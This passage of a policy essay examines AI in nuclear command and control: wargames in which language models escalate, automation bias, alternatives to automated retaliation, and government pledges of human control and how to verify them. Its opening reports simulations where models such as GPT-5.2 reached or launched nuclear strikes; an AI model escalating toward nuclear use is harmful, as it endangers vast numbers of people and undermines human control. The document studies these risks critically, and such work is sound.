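| Payne, with deadline | Lead a country that loses if it is behind at the end | Reached tactical use or higher in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a country that cannot suffer retaliation | Launched in every run |

GPT-5.2's behavior depends largely on the prompt, the rules and the available options, so it has no single rate of nuclear use that a government could consult before adopting it. Jensen and colleagues add that a military version with its own instructions and documents might behave differently and would need its own tests.

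The games also provide little evidence about how people would behave. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game without people produces evidence only about software. The paper also suggests, plausibly, that the models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and discuss their doubts in private. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a separate game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and considers the cause of the escalation still unknown.

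A model has nothing real at stake in a wargame. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Human players do not face death in a wargame either, but they know what dying would mean, and their careers may depend on their judgement.

Some researchers still see a use for these simulations. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes supplying a model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then using it to explore a war over Taiwan in 2030. The aim is to find possibilities that planners have missed, not to predict what will happen. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, is stricter. When a model both plays the countries and determines the outcomes of their actions, its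 assumptions can be mistaken for results. Matlin would use open-ended games only to look for faults in AI systems, and would not let such games influence policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

A chatbot playing a president is also very different from a warning system. Checking whether a heat signature comes from a missile involves no bargaining, bluffing or concern for reputation. The dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin propose would match an attack to responses chosen in advance, so Payne's results are not evidence that it would escalate. The results are more relevant to a model that helps write those responses in peacetime or suggests one during a crisis.

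### People who take advice from machines

AI already helps prepare the information that nuclear commanders use. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data. A person who receives such an analysis can reject it, but may fail to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement.

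Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries for their 2024 paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on AI also depended on how difficult the task was and how confident people were in their own ability.

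If the same pattern holds in government, a short introduction to an AI system could make officials more likely to trust it when it is wrong. However, the participants were members of the public doing a simple task. Missile-warning officers train for years and know how their sensors fail, which should protect them somewhat. Presidents have much less practice. Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether a model's tendencies change its users' decisions.

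### How a recommendation shapes a four-minute decision

In the earlier example of manual mode, the president had four minutes to deliberate and saw a single recommendation, to fire 50 warheads. That recommendation had an advantage over every other choice because it was ready, and the president could accept it in a few seconds. Suppose that explaining and discussing each alternative takes 90 seconds. The president could then consider two alternatives and have one minute left to ask whether the attack was real.

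A menu of several options would help, but whoever writes it still decides what to leave out. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of crisis questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association fears that commanders in a hurry will receive menus that omit more creative solutions. A president choosing from a list of strikes might not think to call the other leader.

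The president's deference to the system could matter more than the extra time it provides. The table illustrates this with 100 false alarms that have got past the warning officers, and all its figures are invented. The assumptions are that a president who thinks independently rejects 80 of them, and that a president who sees a machine's recommendation accepts it unchecked half the time.

| Assumed case | False alarms that reach the president | Mistaken launches |
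|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 100 | 20 |
| System recommends a strike | 100 | 60 |
| Same, but extra time lets an independent president reject 90% | 100 | 55 |
| System recommends a strike, but first filters out 90 false alarms | 10 | 6 |

The recommendation triples the number of mistaken launches, and the extra time barely reduces that number. The extra time alone would make the president safer only if he or she accepted the recommendation without checking it in fewer than about one in nine cases.

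### How decision support could slow a crisis

The last row of the table shows the best argument for decision support. Software that recognises most false alarms could prevent more mistakes than deference causes. In this example, it would have to filter out at least two thirds of the false alarms. It is uncertain whether it could, because the false alarms that get past experienced officers are likely to be the hardest to recognise, and software that relies on the same faulty data as the officers may make the same error.

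A system can check the data without recommending a strike. It could report that radar has not confirmed the attack, or list innocent explanations for the same signals. The president would then have more reason to wait, and would not have to overrule a machine to do so. This approach keeps most of the benefit of machine support, although people could still trust a mistaken all-clear.

AI could also widen the range of options that leaders consider. Panda and Reddie suggest using it to help human players think through how an adversary might respond, to prepare more detailed exercises and to find patterns in the notes afterwards. In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) similarly argues for using AI to understand how a war might escalate, but rejects letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. This work takes place before a crisis, when people have time to notice a poor suggestion.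 During an attack, more options could make things worse by giving leaders more to read, which is part of Slovic and Lin's concern about information overload.

The LessWrong critique also describes hypothetical AI systems that could veto an escalation but never start one. Such a veto could stop a mistaken launch, but it could also block retaliation against a real attack, and an enemy would try to trigger it. A system that only advised the president to pause would be less dangerous, because the president could overrule it.

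## What could protect retaliation without automating the launch decision?

Automation is meant for an attack that kills the president, cuts the president off or arrives too fast for a decision. Other measures address the same danger by helping weapons, leaders and communications survive, or by letting people wait before they commit to a launch. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin named three alternatives to automation: a more robust second-strike capability, pre-emption, and putting adversaries under equal time pressure.

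### The three options of 2019

Nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack would let the United States decide how to respond afterward. Lowther and McGiffin suggested putting new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, which would radically change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. They listed the deaths of many Americans in the first strike among the drawbacks, but a dead hand would not prevent those deaths either, since it would respond to warheads already in flight. More survivable forces improve crisis stability because they make attacking less rewarding, which raises the opponent's critical risk, the threshold at which it would strike first.

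Pre-emption means attacking first when intelligence shows that the enemy is about to attack. Lowther and McGiffin called this "antithetical to American values" but thought it might be preferable to the destruction of American society. Pre-emption would depend on correct intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Suppose an adversary really plans to attack in 5 crises out of 100, and that American intelligence detects 4 of these but also wrongly reports an attack in 5 of the other 95. More than half of the pre-emptive strikes (5 of 9) would then start a nuclear war that nobody had planned. An adversary that knew of the policy would also think an American attack more likely, which could push its estimate of that likelihood above its critical risk. Even a successful strike would probably leave Russia with enough submarines and mobile missiles to retaliate.

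Equal time pressure means placing American missiles close to an adversary, or on ships and submarines, so that its leaders have as little time to decide as the president. Lowther and McGiffin argued that fear of such short warning produced the INF Treaty of 1987. The history gives this some support, since American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in the early 1980s and left by 1991 under the treaty. But the Soviet Union was also developing Perimeter in those years, so fear may lead a government to automate as well as negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that the plan would fail if one power, such as China, refused to take part. Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024), in *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, thought alarm about those weapons was misplaced but warned that they could cause unintended escalation in new ways. Of the three options, only a second-strike force that is more likely to survive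 an attack gives both sides more reason to wait.

### Riding out an attack

Submarines already at sea are the easiest way to delay a launch decision without losing the ability to retaliate. The UK government explains in *The UK's nuclear deterrent* that it does not keep its submarines in port until a crisis because they would be more exposed to a pre-emptive strike, sending them out could look aggressive, and the savings would be small. A submarine on patrol can raise its readiness unnoticed.

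Mobile missiles can also survive an attack, but Americans have been reluctant to live near them. Von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, recounts a Pentagon plan to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads in Nevada and Utah. Both states rejected it. The Pentagon put 50 of the missiles in existing silos and adopted launch under attack, another name for launch on warning, as an "interim" measure that is still in force.

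Silos may be less vulnerable than this history suggests. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survived a Russian attack, a much larger share than the 10 per cent assumed in the earlier worked example. The true figure depends on the accuracy of Russian missiles, which American hawks have overestimated before. According to von Hippel, Soviet missiles in 1991 were still not accurate enough to do what the hawks had feared in the 1970s.

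New submarines take a long time to build. Gossrow (2026) reports in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* that work rates on the first Columbia-class submarine have more than doubled, but the navy will not have the whole class until around 2040.

### An order that the president can cancel

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, thinks presidents wrongly see only two choices: launching at once or doing nothing. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a third, "decide under attack". The president would order a strike that begins a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles.

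| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | Retaliation | Nuclear war by mistake |
| Do nothing | Possibly no retaliation, if the president dies | A close call |
| Order a delayed strike | Retaliation, even if the president dies | The president cancels the strike |

The delayed strike resembles level 3 on the scale of automation because it goes ahead unless someone stops it. However, a president orders it in response to a particular warning, and crews carry it out. The president must also survive long enough to give the order, so a missile that arrived before officers had set up the conference would prevent the strike.

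Winnefeld considers a mistaken strike extremely unlikely. It would take a false warning, a delayed order and then the loss of the command system, or of the president with no successor available. But cancelling a delayed order may be harder than he suggests. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who managed British nuclear policy, warns that a cancellation might not reach a submarine in time unless the launch is set for much later. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019) writes that officials would advise a prime minister in doubt to hold back the order until the last safe moment. If a false alarm led to a delayed order, and the cancellation had a 99 per cent chance of reaching each of eight submarines, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that at least one would fire.

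Repeating the message for several hours would improve those odds. Falcone and colleagues point out that backup links would still work if no attack had taken place, but they concede that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly and then disrupt communications. The navy could require a second message before any submarine fired, but then an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the command system.

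### Sturdier links and more successors

The US Navy's E-6B Mercury aircraft relay launch orders to submarines if ground stations are lost. The Navy plans to replace them with 31 E-130Js, about twice the number of E-6Bs, according to Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs*. Seapower Magazine's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet* (2026) reports that the first airframe arrived in October 2026 without its communications equipment. Singsit's *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft* (2026) reports that the company received $1.13 billion a month later to deliver three test aircraft.

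Extra links help most when one attack cannot destroy them all. If an enemy has an independent 60 per cent chance of cutting each link, its chance of cutting every link is 22 per cent when there are three and 5 per cent when there are six. Aircraft parked together at their home base in Oklahoma would count as one link, because a single warhead could destroy them all.

Lowther doubted that modernised communications would be enough, because they might not speed up the decision and cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses might still disable them. Speed matters less to a country that can wait, but its communications still have to survive.

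Someone must also survive to give the order. In the earlier example, there was a 20 per cent chance that nobody would, and a reliable automatic system cut this to 1 per cent. Two extra successors, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being killed or cut off, would reduce it to 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Successors could therefore provide about the same protection as the automatic system if they were in different places and each had the codes, briefers and links needed to act. Winnefeld warns that getting an order from a successor would currently be very difficult.

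Britain's prime minister can appoint nuclear deputies in a crisis. American arrangements have been less clear. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, describes notes from a 1964 briefing in which authority passed from the president to the vice president and then to the defense secretary. There was no vice president at the time, so the defense secretary would have been next under this plan, but by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. A crew that received conflicting orders from two people would not know which to obey, so a government has to settle the order of succession beforehand.

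### Eisenhower's advance permission

President Dwight Eisenhower prepared for an attack that might kill or cut off the national leadership by giving senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use them against attacking bombers. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

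Eisenhower tried hard to limit the risk. Burr (2001) recounts that he tightened the wording of the instructions himself so that nobody would assume authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven top commanders were to read them, and their permission lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor. But the instructions also covered a major conventional attack on American forces abroad, so a commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

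A more basic weakness in the Atlantic commander's orders is that he could have mistaken a widespread communications breakdown for the destruction of Washington. Under the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, which is only partly declassified, he had to try every means of communication. If all of them failed, he could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred.

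In January 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy kept the instructions anyway, and in 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version.

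Until October 1968, commanders who lost the president during an attack were to order a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, no matter which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* records that President Johnson's advisers proposed allowing a limited response against one country and requiring commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." A response fixed in advance can be wrong for the actual attack whether a machine or an officer carries it out, although an officer has a chance to notice the mistake.

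Predelegation also lets more people make a fatal mistake. If each of seven commanders had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of wrongly using this authority, the combined risk would be about 0.7 per cent a year, slightly more than for the automatic system in the earlier example. The real risk was probably much lower, because a commander could act only in an extreme emergency. It is not known whether any such permission is still in force, but in 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who said that some elements were.

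### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. Forces News reports that the prime minister can choose one of four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command.

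According to Gower, a commander may open the prime minister's letter only after a long and complicated set of checks. The defence ministry does not keep old letters once they are replaced, tompashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (July 2026). Because the letters are secret, an enemy must allow for retaliation whatever they say. A prime minister can therefore deter an attack without having decided to retaliate, which would not be possible with a working automatic system.

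British missiles have no permissive action links, the locks that open only with a code from higher command, because a submarine may have to fire after London has been destroyed. This weakens protection against unauthorised use. UK Defence Journal notes that a commander with the crew's support could launch without receiving any code. A launch still requires several people to cooperate, and two officers other than the commander must authenticate a normal launch order. The missiles have also had no assigned targets since 1994, and they are now normally at several days' notice to fire, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

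Crews may also refuse to launch. In a published reply to Gower, Robert Forsyth, a former Polaris submarine officer, wrote that he and a fellow officer had privately agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a gap in Britain's defences. A crew independent enough to stop a mistaken launch is also less certain to obey a valid order, which could give an enemy some hope of escaping retaliation.

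### Von Hippel and Costlow on land-based missiles

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, wants the United States to give up the option of launching land-based missiles on warning. He mainly fears that a president with less than ten minutes to decide would order a launch because of a false alarm. He cites Bruce Blair's account of two false alarms in which warning crews were fired for taking eight minutes, instead of the required three, to reach a conclusion. He also quotes George Lee Butler, the first head of Strategic Command, who said that planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" because U.S. forces could not destroy enough targets after riding out an attack.

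Von Hippel added that no system existed to deal with a "mistaken or unauthorized launch". Test missiles carry explosive charges that can destroy them if they go off course, but armed missiles do not, because the Pentagon fears that an enemy could obtain the destruct code. The charges work only while the engines are burning, so they would give a president a few minutes at most to correct a mistake.

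In *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (2024), Matthew Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, disputed both parts of the argument. He listed safeguards that von Hippel had left out, including manual locks, safing pins and the ability of other launch centres to block a launch. He also argued that launching under attack deters an enemy, because the enemy might use thousands of warheads on silos that were empty by the time they arrived. The National Security Archive reports similar reasoning in President Reagan's nuclear guidance and describes launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain".

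In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) replied that Costlow had described protections against unauthorised launch, whereas his own article was about a launch that the president authorises by mistake. He doubted that the threat to launch silo missiles adds much deterrence beyond that of the roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea. Because the Pentagon had resisted change for decades, he concluded that the only solution was to scrap the land-based missiles, and he saw the delays and rising costs of their replacement as an opportunity to do so.

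Costlow was right to correct von Hippel's article, which said that there were no protections against unauthorised launch. But locks and pins cannot prevent a launch when a genuine order is based on a false warning, so the main objection stands. Costlow's deterrence argument is also weaker than it sounds. An attacker would need 800 warheads, not thousands, to aim two at each of 400 silos, and would use them up whether or not the United States launched before they landed.

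A president could end launch on warning without scrapping the land-based missiles, by ordering planners to stop preparing for it. Winnefeld would keep the missiles in case a technical fault disabled those on submarines. Congress now requires at least 400 land-based missiles, so changing the procedure would be much faster than abolishing them.

### Comparing the options

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above, and the times are rough estimates for the United States.

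| Option | Survives decapitation? | Risk of mistaken launch | Risk of unauthorised launch | Opponent's fear of attack | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines and mobile missiles | Only if someone can give an order | Low | Low with code locks | Low, unless forces disperse suddenly | A decade or more |
| Pre-emption | Only if it prevents the attack | High | Low | Very high | Months for the policy, years for better intelligence |
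| Equal time pressure | No | Higher, mainly on the opponent's side | Low | Very high | Years |
| Sturdier communications | Yes, if a leader survives | Low | Low | Low | Years |
| Dispersed successors | Yes, if one can reach the forces | Low | Low, if the succession is clear | Low | Months |
| Delayed order | Yes, if the president gives it in time | Low to moderate | Low | Low | Months to years |
| Predelegation | Yes | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | Months |
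| Letters of last resort | Yes | Low | Moderate | Low | Months to years, if locks must change |
| No launch on warning from silos | No | Much lower | Unchanged | Lower | Months |
| Full automation | Yes, while sensors and links work | High | Low for crews, uncertain for hackers | High | Years |

A country with many submarines at sea, such as the United States, gains most from sturdier communications, successors kept in separate places and an end to launch on warning. A delayed order would also help if the navy could show that cancellations reliably reach its submarines. Letters of last resort would suit the United States less than Britain, because the United States would have to remove the code locks from its submarines.

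A country with a smaller, land-based force has fewer good choices. A delayed order is of little use if hardly any missiles survive the delay, and sealed letters suit crews who can stay hidden for weeks, which silo crews cannot do. China would gain most from mobile missiles that can leave their bases quickly and from communications that can still reach them. Predelegation would be quicker, but Chinese leaders have long put control over their missiles ahead of survivability. Dispersing successors would take few resources, but purges have left only Xi Jinping and one general on the commission that commands the forces. Until China's mobile missiles and submarines are more secure, launching on warning and using software to speed it up will remain tempting.

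## What have governments promised about human control, and can it be checked?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. None of these promises is part of a treaty. They cover different steps between a missile warning and a launch, so a system that breaks one promise may comply with another.

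### The wording of the pledges

The table gives the main commitments, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Date | Government | Scope of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever AI its systems use |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
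| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | China | Human control of "all relevant weapons systems", with people taking "ultimate responsibility" |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop, "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", with oversight by the country's highest leaders |

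The American, British and French promise of 2022 goes furthest because it covers "informing" a decision. Read literally, it requires people to take part in judging a warning as well as in ordering a launch. But it applies only to "critical" actions, which weakens it because each government decides for itself which actions are critical. In 2026 the Trump administration dropped the word "critical" but kept "informing and executing".

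The understanding between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons but not mentioning warnings, advice or the sending of orders. It was still a diplomatic success for Washington, since a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly asked China and Russia earlier in 2024 to match the allied promise (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*). China's own statement a year later covers weapons in general and does not single out nuclear ones.

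Russia has preferred to make its own statements. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. That objection is reasonable, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that governments still lack a shared understanding of that term and of "human in the loop". But Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no more precise. Perimeter would meet that standard if officers in a bunker give the final order, and a more automatic version might too if national leaders had to switch it on.

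The newest promise is also the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This wording covers conventional war as well as nuclear war, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", since a person who switches on a system and watches it fire is involved. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

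### From policy to prohibition in Congress

Congress wrote part of the promise into law in Section 1638 of its annual defence policy act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person must do, such as giving an order or turning a key. Failing to object does not count, so the principle conflicts with level 3 on the scale of automation, where a launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

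The sentence states a policy but does not prohibit any particular system or set a penalty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Encode also says that no American law had previously governed AI in nuclear weapons systems.

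The act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, has many sections on AI. They cover subjects such as logistics, vehicle maintenance and biological data, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The Arms Control Association's list of commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, includes section 1638 but nothing from the 2026 act.

In June 2026 two Senate bills proposed prohibitions. One of them, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select nuclear targets or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This could affect even Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, in which software matches an attack to a prepared response and the president approves it. Each response has its own targets, so the software would arguably be selecting them.

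Gillibrand's bill also sets conditions for other high-risk military uses of AI:

- realistic testing, including against an enemy's countermeasures where feasible;
- logs that investigators can examine afterwards;
- written approval from a senior official, and normally 15 days' notice to Congress;
- an identified decision-maker with the "authority and practical ability" to override the system.

The word "practical" matters because a president might have the authority to override an automatic system but could not use it before hearing of the attack. In the earlier example of automatic mode, the system authorised a response two minutes after the enemy's launch.

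The other bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the yearly defence act, would prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force in general, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

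Neither prohibition was law in early December 2026. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to begin debating the committee's bill, according to BillTrack50 (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, based on its own bill and the one the House had passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had published separate versions that day. A ban will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

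A ban on AI would also fail to rule out a dead hand, which does not need AI. Perimeter's sensors used 1980s technology, and a simple rule could connect such sensors to a launch order. A law against launching without a human order would cover any technology.

### Appeals from the United Nations and Rome

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish and carry out policies that keep AI-enabled command systems under human control and affirm that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so no government has to comply.

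Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in July 2026 that the major military powers have generally resisted binding rules on military AI, and that the United States and its allies have favoured voluntary guidelines. In 2023 the State Department drafted a voluntary declaration on military AI that included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version leaves out that promise.

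At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. They wanted governments to act with help from researchers and the companies that develop advanced AI. That help makes sense because, as Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative writes, the people who build such models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Kimball, who spoke at the laureates' meeting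 near Rome, thought the companies had a moral responsibility to help but could not be counted on to do so.

Kimball proposed "firebreaks", technical barriers that stop a machine from causing a nuclear launch without human approval. For example, the computers that help with early warning would have no physical connection to the launch system, so a person would have to read the warning on one system and give the order on another. Such a barrier would prevent an automatic launch, but a person could still believe a false warning and pass it on.

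Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by misjudgement or without authority. She argues that AI undermines three assumptions of earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used.

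A good review might have prevented the false alarms of June 1980, because an outsider could have asked why NORAD's test messages had the same format as a real attack warning. A country can also review its own systems without trusting a rival or revealing secrets to it. But a secret review does not reassure other countries, and the government may ignore its findings.

### What a bare pledge leaves open

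A government could promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and keep that promise, yet still let software largely determine the decision. The software might select which signals reach the warning officers. If it falsely reported an attack, the president could freely and deliberately decide to retaliate. The software might also present a single recommended strike. Automation bias makes people likely to accept such a recommendation, and the promise does not require anyone to offer alternatives.

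A pledge also sets no minimum time for deliberation. The president in the earlier example of manual mode had four minutes to deliberate, and would have had only one if the submarine's missiles had taken 12 minutes to arrive instead of 15. Williams doubts that human control means much when people must rely on AI to keep up. A government can't give its leaders more time than an attacker allows, but it can promise not to require a decision before the warheads land.

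Finally, a leader could approve a launch in advance, either by authorizing an officer to order it or by programming a machine to carry it out. A pledge of human control with no further detail does not distinguish between the two.

### Is automatic mode compatible with the pledges?

Lowther and McGiffin could argue that automatic mode keeps a person in control, because the president chose every response and switched the system on. Whether that argument works depends on how the government's promise is worded.

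| Commitment | Would automatic mode break it? |
|---|---|
| American, British and French promise of 2022 | Probably, because software alone would judge that an attack was under way |
| Biden–Xi understanding | Arguable, because the president chose the response beforehand |
| Section 1638 | Arguable, because launch crews would still turn keys |
| Russia's statement, if Russia built such a system | Arguable, because top leaders would have to switch it on |
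| UN resolution 80/23 | Yes, because the system would start the launch by itself |
| Gillibrand's bill | Yes, if the software counts as AI under the bill's definition |

The doubt about section 1638 comes from the phrase "in execution of decisions by the President". If a decision made three years earlier counts, the crews who carry it out supply the positive human actions. This reading goes against the section's purpose, which Encode describes as keeping the final authorisation under human control. But a lawyer could defend the reading, and a government might want to rely on it in a crisis.

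A tighter pledge would require that, after a warning, someone with authority to order a launch judge that particular attack and give the order, and that silence never count as approval. This would prohibit levels 3 and 4 but allow most alternatives to automation. Predelegation would comply, because an officer would make the judgement. Britain's letters of last resort, Admiral Winnefeld's delayed order and a Perimeter system in which the bunker crew was free to refuse would also comply. The tighter wording would still not prevent a president from accepting a machine's advice without thinking.

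### Why software cannot be counted like missiles

New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile because warheads are physical objects that take time to move. They could also detect cheating without seeing every missile. If one side had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, inspecting ten missiles at random would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles.

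Random inspection does not work this way for launch software. The same computers could run Lowther and McGiffin's system in manual or automatic mode, and the difference might be one setting. Inspectors could find the system in manual mode on every visit, and the owner could switch it to automatic an hour after they left. A government could also show them one version of the program and install another later. Inspectors who studied the code closely enough to rule this out would learn how to attack the system, so no nuclear power is likely to let them. Satellite images can't show which software is installed either.

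*Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, accepts that international limits on AI would be hard to verify. It recommends that governments impose limits on themselves and use AI to strengthen human oversight. Self-imposed limits can prevent accidents at home even if a rival doubts that they are being followed.

A government would also gain less from secretly breaking a human-control pledge than from secretly adding warheads. Hidden warheads are still useful in a war, but an automatic launch system deters only enemies that know it exists, so a government that wanted to threaten its rivals with one would have to break its pledge openly. Governments may still have other reasons to build one secretly. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in secret, partly to reassure its own leaders.

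### What could be checked

Governments could start by exchanging written descriptions of how a warning becomes an order. These would cover where they use AI, who has to act at each step and what happens if that person does not respond. Kimball suggests regular reports to a standing group of government experts. Nobody could prove that a description was complete, but a government that gave a false one would run some risk of exposure by a defector, a leak or an intercepted message. The exchange would also force governments to say what they mean by "human control". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

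Procedures leave more evidence than software does. A host country could show visitors that warning screens and launch controls are on separate equipment, and that a launch requires several people to each take a physical action. A visit would prove this only for one site on one day, but it would still be useful because a country that wanted to cheat would have to maintain a second set of equipment and train people to use it.

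Exercises could show how people behave if observers watched officers handle a simulated warning and timed each step. A launch order two minutes after the first alarm would suggest that no president had taken part, because on Blair's timeline officers would still be assessing the warning. Watching from a distance is much less informative, as American intelligence found when the Soviet Union tested Perimeter in 1984.

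Each country could also plant mistaken recommendations in exercises to test whether its own officers think independently. If officers accept half of them, five planted errors give a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one lapse. If they accept one in twenty, it takes about 60 to give a 95 per cent chance. This is far more practical than measuring how often a warning system raises a false agreed alarm. However, officers may be more careful in an exercise than in a real emergency, or less careful because they know nothing is at stake.

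Other countries would probably never see these test results, but legislatures could. Gillibrand's bill would give the congressional armed services committees a summary of the testing and the names of the people accountable. China and Russia have no comparable independent legislature, so the United States would reveal more about its own compliance than it learned about theirs. That imbalance is a reason to exchange descriptions and visits on equal terms, but domestic testing is just as worthwhile despite it.

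None of these checks could prove that a country had no hidden automatic system, but together they could show that its ordinary procedures, equipment and training all depended on people. Such a country would find it harder to switch suddenly to automatic launch.

### Can the pledges last without arms control?

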